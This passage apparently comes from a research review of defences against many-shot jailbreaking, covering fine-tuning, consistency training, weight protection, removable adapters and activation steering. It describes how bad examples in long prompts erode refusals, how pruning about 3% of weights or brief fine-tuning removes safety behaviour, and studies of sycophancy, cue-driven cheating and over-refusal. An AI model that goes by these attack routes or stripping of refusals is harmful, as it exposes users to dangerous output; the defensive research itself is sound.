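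Lowering the starting odds of the bad behavior is therefore enough for every prompt in the training data, but it fails on prompts with a few more examples. Anil and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on longer prompts should do more to flatten the slope, so that the odds rise more slowly as examples are added.

### Whether useful learning was lost

The training also flattened the curve for good answers. Anil and colleagues think the model had nothing left to learn from examples of good answers, but the training may instead have damaged its in-context learning.

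For supervised fine-tuning, the first explanation is more likely. The model still learned from bad replies as quickly as before in prompts with the same format, so it had not lost in-context learning. The intercept for good answers also did not rise, although it might have if the model had become worse at producing them.

After reinforcement learning, the curve for good answers also became flat, but it moved up, which means the prepared answers became less likely. This result is harder to interpret because a model that had stopped learning from its prompt could produce such a curve. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had instead changed how it phrased good answers, because the training also included general examples of helpful behavior. This is plausible, since harmful examples still had their usual effect on this model too.

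However, these curves cover only an assistant's good and bad replies, so they cannot rule out damage to other kinds of in-context learning.

### A small model that resisted the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Each example had to fit in 8,192 tokens, so the total was at most 33 million tokens, about 3% of what Anil and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. But the attack prompts were much longer, with 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults.

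In half of these prompts, the bad dialogue used the model's standard markers for who is speaking. In the other half, the whole dialogue was inside one user message, with invented speaker labels. The second format prepared the model for attacks on services that use input sanitization, which removes the standard markers from anything a user types.

The researchers then tested the model on four sets of attacks. Two drew on the same sources as the training data but used new examples, and two came from other sources. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 100 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The long prompts had 48 examples, except those from the third source of harmful questions, which had 28.

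| Attack | Original model, no examples | Original model, long prompt | Fine-tuned model, no examples | Fine-tuned model, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source 1 (used in training) | 95 | 56 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, source 2 (new) | 99 | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Harmful questions, source 3 (new) | 99 | 79 | 100 | 96 |
| Insults (used in training) | 98 | 4 | 98 | 100 |

After fine-tuning, the model did about as well with a long prompt as with no examples, as the first condition of selective suppression requires. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were similar, and the share of appropriate answers to the insult prompts rose from 3% to 97%. The results for the two new sources also show that the model had not just memorized responses to its training questions.

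The slope for insults also changed, from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. For the first source of harmful questions, the slope was still negative, at −0.011, but only half as steep as with input sanitization alone. For the second source, it became positive. The model still responded to the bad examples there, but further examples made the prepared harmful answer less likely and led the model to refuse.

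The sampled answers are stronger evidence than the slopes. The original model's slope for insults was already shallow, yet the model gave appropriate answers to only 4% of the long prompts.

Input sanitization alone raised the share of appropriate answers to at least 99% for the harmful questions. It worked much less well against insults, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated only 27% of answers appropriate. Adding fine-tuning raised this to 99%.

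Ackerman and Panickssery also tried including some of the fake assistant's bad replies in the loss. They hoped that predicting both these and the real assistant's good replies would teach the model to distinguish the two more sharply. In Bayesian terms, this would strengthen the pattern in which a polite answer from the real assistant follows a transcript of bad behavior.

The slopes became much flatter, and tests of the model's answers and other abilities looked good. But the researchers abandoned the method because they thought it was too dangerous to reward a model for producing harmful text, even when the text belonged to a fictional speaker. They also tried steering the model's activations, but that didn't work.

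### Side effects

The fine-tuned model worked out a parity rule from examples as well as the original did. It still refused harmful requests, but it refused fewer harmless ones that looked harmful. This is unusual, since safety training tends to make over-refusal worse. The ordinary conversations in the training data may have helped, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not test a model trained without them.

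The model's style changed more noticeably. Judges comparing refusals side by side often preferred the fine-tuned model's. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals in 67% of cases and the original model's in 15%. The original model tended to repeat a stock sentence, while the fine-tuned model referred to the request and tried to help.

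In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, for example, the original model gave a detailed list, but the fine-tuned model wrote a short paragraph. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce this effect.

Fine-tuning may also have made the model's answers worse. On real chats from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored answers one at a time, rated 69% of the fine-tuned model's answers appropriate, compared with 78% of the original model's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 21 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a substantial loss is still possible.

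### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning worked better because half of the attack prompts had invented speaker labels. Without these, they say, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The labels may explain why their model resisted attacks from new sources. But they do not explain the earlier failure, because Anil and colleagues found that the slope stayed the same even for the kinds of attack they had trained on.

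Model size may also have affected the results. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was too weak to interpret some invented labels, which would explain why input sanitization alone helped so much. Larger models might interpret the labels better and be harder to protect. Anil and colleagues had also found steeper slopes in the larger models of the Claude 2.0 family. Yet before fine-tuning, the small Llama model had very readily learned to insult users, so the defense cannot have worked just because the model was generally weak at learning from bad examples.

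Anil and colleagues tested their targeted training in a short context window, with no more than 30 examples, fewer than the 48 in most of the later tests. This limits how much their success proves, but it does not explain the disagreement, because the two studies' results conflict at prompt lengths that both covered.

The fine-tuned Llama model might still give way in longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope with hundreds of examples. But those longer tests used models without this kind of training, so they don't show whether a slope flattened by training would stay flat in prompts longer than those used in training.

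Another difference is the number-sequence puzzles, which probably helped the model keep its ability to learn from examples. It is less clear how they would flatten the slope for harmful behavior. They might have had an indirect effect, because a model that ignored every example would do badly on the puzzles, so it had to treat harmful and harmless examples differently. However, the model that Anil and colleagues trained had no puzzles to discourage it from ignoring all examples, and it still kept learning from the harmful ones.

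The length of the training prompts seems a better explanation. If each bad example multiplies the odds by four, 48 examples multiply them by about 10²⁹. Lowering the starting odds enough to offset this would be very difficult, so training is more likely to change how the model responds to the examples. With only ten examples, lowering the starting odds may be enough.

The same difference makes the later result less impressive, because all its test prompts were within the range of lengths used in training, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times as many examples as in training. A useful experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with at most 10 examples per prompt and one with up to 48, then test both with several hundred examples. Adding and removing the invented labels and the puzzles separately would show what each contributes.

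### Examples that contradict what a model knows

Experiments on harmless tasks also suggest that training can change how strongly a model responds to some examples without weakening all in-context learning. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification examples with the labels reversed, so that a positive film review was marked "negative". Large models could often follow these examples despite the labels' usual meanings. After instruction tuning, models relied more on the usual meanings and were less likely to follow the reversed labels.

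But when the researchers replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", instruction tuning made the models better at learning from the examples. The same training made models resist examples that contradicted their priors and learn better from examples that did not, which is close to what selective suppression needs.

The distinction is the wrong one for safety, though, because a user might reverse labels for a good reason, and an example of harmful behavior need not contradict any fact the model knows. The prompts were also much shorter than those in a typical many-shot attack, so the resistance might disappear with more examples.

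Fine-tuning can also reverse the effect. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary symbols, which made the models better at following reversed labels. Developers who add tasks like these to protect useful in-context learning should check that the tasks don't also make the model more responsive to harmful examples.

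### Training a model to be consistent

The fine-tuned Llama model may have changed its style because it learned from text written by people or other models. Consistency training uses the model's own answers instead. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two forms of it at Google DeepMind.

In the simpler form, the researchers give the model a plain harmful request and save its refusal. They then put the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario, and fine-tune the model to respond with the saved refusal. For a many-shot attack, the plain prompt would be the final question alone, and the jailbreak prompt would put the bad examples before it. This would train the model quite directly to meet the first condition of selective suppression.

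Irpan and colleagues used several kinds of jailbreak, including hiding a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. This selection matters because consistency training preserves whatever the model does with the plain prompt. If the model already complies with a dangerous request, the method can make it comply more consistently.

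On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, the method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, answering only 75.5% of them when averaged over two test sets. These sets contained 191 requests in total, chosen because they were likely to cause needless refusals, so the figure does not measure everyday use. The researchers deliberately left out the training data usually used to reduce over-refusal, and they expect that adding it would help.

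The second form of consistency training acts on the model's activations. It minimizes

Loss = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t; jailbreak) − h₀(l, t; plain)‖²

Here h is the activation at layer l and position t when the model being trained processes the jailbreak, and h₀ is the activation when the original model processes the plain request. The average covers only the ending that both prompts share. In a many-shot attack, that shared text would include the final question, so the method would directly oppose the drift in activations that Chen and colleagues measured. But it might also remove useful information that the context adds to a question, such as the meaning of a newly defined word.

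This method caused fewer needless refusals but was much less effective against jailbreaks. The table compares the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

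The two forms also work differently inside the model. Irpan and colleagues studied this by training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Training the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue made its activations on the two prompts less alike. So a model can learn to resist a cue without processing the prompt as if the cue were absent. This fits the idea that training can change a model's decision without removing the information it picked up from context, although the experiment involved only one small model.

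The evidence for training on a model's own answers is mixed. In the sycophancy experiments, training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than training on the models' own. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, it answered more harmless requests on one test after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after training on its own. Using a model's own answers may matter mainly when the alternative comes from a much weaker model.

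Training against sycophancy by matching answers did not reduce scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and two models' scores rose slightly. But MMLU does not measure how much a model gains from examples. Irpan and colleagues also warn that consistency training might teach a model to ignore too much information.

In later research with a similar approach, Gautam and colleagues compared four consistency methods for reducing sycophancy in five models. One of their measures is the probability of the wrong answer with the user's hint minus its probability without the hint. The same subtraction could measure resistance to bad examples at each number of shots.

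*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request made directly, using only 100 harmful requests. The test uses another 100 requests in the same format, so it measures generalization to new requests more than to new kinds of attack.

### Harm that develops over a conversation

A many-shot attack uses an invented dialogue in which someone else has written the assistant's bad replies. A model that has learned to distrust such dialogues may still be vulnerable to a multi-turn attack, because it writes the earlier replies itself and no single request has to look harmful.

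*TRACE* (2026) cites two benchmarks showing that a model can respond safely to individual turns but still be unsafe over a whole conversation. It trains a model on single requests and answers, then evaluates it on multi-turn attacks, which is a demanding test of generalization. To limit the effect on other abilities, the method penalizes large gradients from the safety data. This does not require a separate batch of ordinary examples, unlike the approach of Ackerman and Panickssery, who used harmless conversations and puzzles.

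*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates a model's decision about how to treat a conversation from its response. It rewards the model when this decision matches a label the researchers already have, and doesn't apply the training signal to the response itself. Most existing methods instead train on safe replies or use another model to score replies, so they can pass that model's mistakes on to the model being trained.

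This approach is attractive for selective suppression because it targets the decision that should resist the context. But the decision and the response depend on shared weights, so changing one could affect the other. The method addresses only scripted attacks, which do not adapt to the model's replies, and *ShallowDefend* leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares two safety-trained models on five multi-turn scenarios and reports that its proposed method fails less often but can still fail. With only five scenarios, even a model that never failed could have a true failure rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials).

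Developers also test their leading models in multi-turn conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in these tests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. These results compare the models' general behavior, not their resistance to many-shot attacks. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the text the company places before a conversation, improved the model's behavior on claude.ai. Researchers therefore need to test a model with and without those instructions to tell how much of its resistance comes from training.

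## Protecting chosen weights from interference

Many-shot jailbreaking does not change a model's weights, so freezing weights cannot stop the attack by itself. But freezing may help when training a model to resist bad examples damages its useful in-context learning, or when later training weakens that resistance. In both cases, new training interferes with something the model could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

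### Making important weights harder to move

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. Training then minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on task A rises when that weight changes, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty grows as each weight moves away from its old value, and it grows fastest for the weights that matter most for task A.

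Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after task A, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. The loss on task B is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 2. The table compares training without a penalty, training with an equally strong quadratic penalty on each weight (5.05, the average of F₁ and F₂), and elastic weight consolidation with λ = 1. The last column estimates the rise in the loss on task A as ½(F₁θ₁² + F₂θ₂²).

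| Training | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum (target 2) | Damage to task A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.16 |

Penalizing changes to every weight equally protects task A fairly well but prevents the network from learning task B. Elastic weight consolidation makes nearly all of the change in the weight that is unimportant for task A, so the network both retains task A and learns task B better than under the equal penalty.

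Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks that learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn. The protected agent learned several games, while the unprotected agent's total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means at least human level in every game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

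For selective suppression, a developer could treat learning from harmless examples as task A and resisting bad examples as task B. The developer would calculate Fᵢ on prompts full of translations, puzzles and arbitrary labels. Once the model had learned to resist bad examples, the developer could recalculate Fᵢ on attack prompts and protect that resistance during later training. Neither of these studies involved language models, so they provide no direct evidence about learning from examples in a prompt.

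Whether this would work depends on how much the two kinds of adaptation rely on the same components. If the same components process harmful and harmless examples, their weights would get high values of Fᵢ, and the penalty would strongly limit changes to them. Training would then have to change the later step that determines whether the model acts on the examples, as selective suppression requires. But if that step relies on the same weights, the penalty would also make it harder for the model to learn to resist harmful examples.

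### Updates that leave chosen functions alone

A spring only discourages damaging changes, whereas gradient projection removes them from each training step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used it to keep safety training from eroding general abilities. Their method has three steps:

1. Take small sets of data that represent the abilities to preserve, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set.
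2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, and collect them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Subtract from the safety gradient g whatever lies along those directions:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, if the preserved ability depends only on the first of two weights, a safety gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A small step in the new direction leaves the loss on the reference data unchanged to a first approximation. Larger steps can still harm the ability, and Sun and colleagues warn that the method gives no overall guarantee. They recompute the reference gradients every few steps because the directions shift as the weights change.

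The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on safety data. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

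Projection kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the loss elsewhere. A larger loss remained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two stages of safety training reduced its IFEval score from 67.3 to 43.3 without projection and to 57.7 with it.

The method mainly protects abilities that the reference data represent. With preference training and reference data about helpfulness alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.9. Data about truthfulness raised it to 3.2, but the model then followed instructions less well. Developers who want to preserve in-context learning should therefore include prompts with many harmless examples in the reference data. Sun and colleagues did not measure how much their models gained from examples, and they did not test prompts full of bad examples. The one jailbreak they tested uses optimization to search for text that defeats a refusal. Projection reduced its success rate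 from 32% to 26% after supervised fine-tuning.

A related method works on a layer's inputs instead of on gradients of the loss. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran ordinary text through a model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. If W is the layer's weight matrix and Δ is a change to it that satisfies ΔK = 0, then

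(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The layer's output on ordinary text stays the same. For example, suppose each input has two numbers, and the second is always 0 for ordinary text. Training can then freely change the weights that multiply the second number, because those changes affect only inputs where that number is not 0. Real text uses nearly every direction at least a little, so the researchers also allow changes along directions that it hardly uses.

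The researchers built K from 1,000 samples of common-sense, math and coding tasks, then trained the model by reinforcement learning on safety data alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on a set of math problems barely changed, from 74.8% to 75.1%. Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 2,000 preserved general abilities better but made safety worse, because each additional function to preserve leaves less room for change.

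The same trade-off could limit selective suppression. To preserve in-context learning this way, K would have to include inputs from many-shot prompts with harmless examples. Training could then change only the model's response to inputs that such prompts rarely produce. If harmful many-shot prompts produced no distinctive inputs, this method could not train resistance to them. Trying it would therefore also be a good test of whether the two kinds of adaptation are separable. Niu and colleagues tested seven sets of harmful requests, but not prompts with accumulating bad examples.

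Projection might also reduce over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training on harmful requests can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, because the gradients of the two overlap. The proposed method finds the main directions associated with refusal and removes them from the gradients of those harmless requests.

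### Finding and freezing the weights behind refusals

A more direct approach would be to find the weights responsible for safety and freeze them. Boyi Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for them in Llama 2 Chat. They gave each weight w the score

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Each weight's score estimates how much the loss L on a set of answers would change if the weight were zero. The researchers calculated one score from refusals of harmful requests and another from ordinary helpful answers, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for helpfulness.

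Setting these weights, fewer than 3% of the 7B model's total, to zero raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The researchers also broke each weight matrix into simpler components and found that about 2.5% of these were critical for safety.

The separation was only partial, since many weights that matter for refusing evidently matter for other things too. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those important for helpfulness, accuracy fell to about 35%. The overlap was greater in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This complicates selective suppression, because in-context learning depends heavily on attention heads.

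Wei and colleagues measured accuracy without any examples in the prompt, so their results do not show whether the damaged models could still learn from such examples. Their attacks added optimized text to a request or changed how the model sampled its answers. The researchers did not test prompts containing harmful examples.

Freezing the safety weights gave disappointing results. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterward.

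| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped noticeably after fine-tuning on 10 examples but very little after 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The frozen weights still do what they did before, but the rest of the network no longer relies on them in the same way.

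Elastic weight consolidation may have a similar weakness, since it lets previously unimportant weights change freely. Gradient projection restricts the combined effect of all the changes, which should make such detours harder, at least when each step is small.

### Keeping unwanted lessons in removable parts

Developers can direct harmful learning into separate weights instead of protecting existing ones. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* with "security vectors", a small set of additional weights that make a model behave harmfully while they are attached.

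The method relies on a model learning little from data it already predicts well. The researchers first train the security vectors on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then keep the vectors attached but fixed while fine-tuning the main weights on new data. Because the combined model already gives harmful answers, harmful data produce only small gradients and barely change the main weights. Data about other subjects still produce useful gradients. After training, the researchers remove the vectors.

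Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful pairs, an average of 55% of the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests received the worst possible harm rating. With security vectors, the figure was 0%. In another experiment, they mixed the harmful data with data for a new task, recalling made-up people's details in a fixed format. With the vectors, the model scored 100% on this task and 0% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst rating, compared with 97% and 54% without them.

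The researchers also tested general knowledge with five examples in the prompt and math with eight. After training on the 1,000 harmful pairs, the scores with security vectors were close to those without. The knowledge score also matched the original model's, but the math score was somewhat lower with or without vectors. This is weak evidence that the method did no serious damage to in-context learning, because the researchers did not report scores without examples, so the gain from examples is unknown. They also did not test whether harmful examples in the prompt could bring the behavior back.

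*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training data in which a desired and an undesired trait occur together. An inoculation adapter is a set of additional weights trained on the undesired trait alone. The researchers attach it to the model, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. They then discard the first adapter and use only the second.

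One of the nine experiments used reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. The basic adapter suppressed misalignment more strongly than inoculation prompting, which tells a model to misbehave during training and removes the instruction afterward. The model spoke French about as much with both methods.

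On average across the nine experiments, the basic adapter also suppressed undesired traits the most, but it preserved less of the desired traits than inoculation prompting. The researchers also tried adapters with gates, which learn when to reduce the adapter's influence. One gated version preserved about as much of the desired traits as ordinary fine-tuning, but suppressed the undesired ones less than the basic adapter did. The confidence intervals were wide, so how much better the adapters are than the alternatives is uncertain. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, which suggests that the benefit comes from what the adapter has learned, not just from attaching an adapter during training.

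An adapter can also represent a trait that instructions cannot bring out. Another experiment trained a model on French text written in a cipher, to teach it French but not the cipher. The original model could not use the cipher when told to, so inoculation prompting failed. With each of the three kinds of adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher.

Riché and colleagues also tested whether other prompts could bring the undesired traits back. After inoculation prompting, misbehavior sometimes returned when the system prompt resembled the original instruction, even if it said the opposite, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." The basic adapter produced no new weaknesses of this kind in the three experiments where the researchers looked for them, but one of the gated versions did so in two of them. An automated search held twenty ten-turn conversations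 with each model it examined and found no prompts that made models trained with the basic adapter more misaligned than the original model. These tests come closer than most to measuring selective suppression, since they vary the context and check whether the behavior changes. But the handwritten tests used short system prompts and the search looked for effective user messages, and neither measured the effect of accumulating examples.

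Developers remove security vectors and inoculation adapters after training, so even if in-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning, they cannot absorb the effects of bad examples in a prompt as they did during training. A developer can use them to keep later fine-tuning from weakening a resistance the model already has, but only by controlling that fine-tuning, because someone else who has the weights can train without them.

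### Training a part of the network in order to delete it

Gradient routing keeps what a model learns from different data in different parts of the main network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) passed all the data through the network normally but used masks to control which weights each piece of data could change. A mask might multiply the gradients by 1 in one region and by 0 elsewhere, so that only the chosen region learns. The developer can later delete that region.

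The researchers trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small part of its early layers. Deleting that part badly damaged the whole model, but a little training on ordinary educational text repaired most of the damage. To see how easily the knowledge would return, they then retrained the model on two virology texts. Its loss on other virology texts was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed items out of the loss calculation hardly changed the result, so the deleted part had held more than those words.

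Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful for a topic, it also helps with related unlabeled data, so training pushes other regions less to learn the same thing. This helps because developers can rarely label every harmful text. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, with only some of the unwanted stories labeled, routing removed more of the unwanted learning than retraining without the labeled stories did. But routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the damage grew as more data was routed.

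Developers could route dialogues of an assistant misbehaving to one region of the network and delete that region after training. The remaining network might then have a lower prior for such behavior. But it could still learn the behavior from examples in a prompt if it kept a general ability to continue patterns, just as a prompt can restore knowledge that unlearning removed. Cloud and colleagues tested whether retraining could restore the deleted abilities, but not whether examples in a prompt could.

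### Whether suppressed behavior returns after more training

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well suppression survives later training. The researchers trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behavior in several ways, and then trained the models further.

Their first kind of model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. The researchers counted how often the cue changed an answer from the correct option to the one it suggested. Besides supervised fine-tuning, they tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's answers to the same question. They also proposed PEARL, which adds to GRPO by having the model continue from earlier bad answers, cut off partway through, and rewarding it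 for recovering.

The table shows how often cues succeeded against gpt-oss-20B. Before suppression, the rate was 70.3%.

| Method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 more examples that encouraged cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Even unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for every method, so developers who train resistance into a model should measure it again after any later training. PEARL was not always the most durable method, since supervised fine-tuning held up better on the smaller Qwen3-4B after 2,000 examples of cheating.

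A second kind of model, broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data reduced this to 3.8%, but another 18,000 examples of insecure code brought it back to 14.8%. After PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% throughout. Training on unrelated reasoning data had little effect on this behavior. PEARL also preserved multiple-choice accuracy better than the other suppression methods did in both experiments with gpt-oss-20B.

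PEARL's starting points resemble a many-shot attack in that the model has to behave well after text in which an assistant has already misbehaved. But that text is the beginning of a single answer, while a many-shot prompt contains a long series of complete answers. The misleading cues do test whether the model resists the prompt, but each prompt contained only one cue, and He and colleagues did not test harmful examples. They also did not restrict which weights the later training could change. Adding elastic weight consolidation or gradient projection at that stage might make the suppression last longer.

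## Holding internal activations in place at run time

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so bad examples can influence the answer only through the activations they produce. If one direction in those activations carries a protected behavior, a developer could stop the context from moving them along that direction and let them vary in all others. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. Steering has weakened some jailbreaks with little loss of general ability, but it failed when Ackerman and Panickssery tried it against many-shot jailbreaking.

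### Adding, erasing and capping

An activation h is a list of numbers, and a direction v is a list of the same length, scaled so that v itself has length 1. The product h·v, called the projection, gives the activation's position along the direction. Three simple operations change it:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv
- Erasing: h′ = h − (h·v)v
- Capping: h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, α. Erasing sets the projection to zero. Capping raises the projection to a threshold τ if it is lower, and otherwise does nothing. (Despite the name, the cap here is a minimum.)

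Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first measures how much the model is acting as its usual polite assistant, so the direction for that behavior is v = (1, 0). The second represents everything else the model has picked up from the prompt. An ordinary prompt produces (4, 3), and a prompt with bad examples produces (1, 3).

| Operation | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with bad examples |
|---|---|---|
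| None | (4, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Adding 2v | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Erasing v | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Capping at τ = 3 | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |

Adding and capping have the same effect on the prompt with bad examples, but adding also pushes the ordinary activation to (6, 3). That may be further than it ever goes naturally, which can make the model's answers worse. If a longer attack with more bad examples lowers the first number to −5, adding 2v raises it only to −3, while the cap still returns it to 3. A developer who relies on adding must choose a shift large enough for the worst prompt and apply it to every prompt.

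None of these operations changes the second number, so in this example the model keeps what it has learned from the context. In a real model, however, useful learning may rely on the same direction. The cap also limits only the projection onto that direction, so the model may still misbehave if the context can produce the same behavior through other directions or through layers after the intervention.

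### The refusal direction

Refusal seems an obvious behavior to hold in place. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. This gave a candidate direction for each layer at each of several token positions, and they kept the one that worked best on separate instructions.

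Erasing that direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

The yoga answer also shows why a simple cap will not protect refusals. Harmless requests should have a low projection on the refusal direction, so a minimum high enough to preserve refusals would make the model refuse everything. A cap suits behavior that should be the same on every prompt, such as staying polite, but refusal should depend on the request and not on the examples that come before it.

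Later research found more than one direction for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. According to *Minionese*, a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies.

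If different kinds of refusal have different directions, a developer might hope to strengthen only some of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, using 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, and questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

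However, steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The test used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% for the harmless ones. Adding a hate-speech direction evidently does not make a model refuse only hate speech. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, with one direction producing moral objections and another producing statements of confusion.

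### Holding a character in place

A developer could instead try to hold the model's whole character steady. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Researchers can use them to steer a trait or monitor it, for instance to detect whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character. They could also use them to check whether a model moves toward a trait as bad examples accumulate in its prompt.

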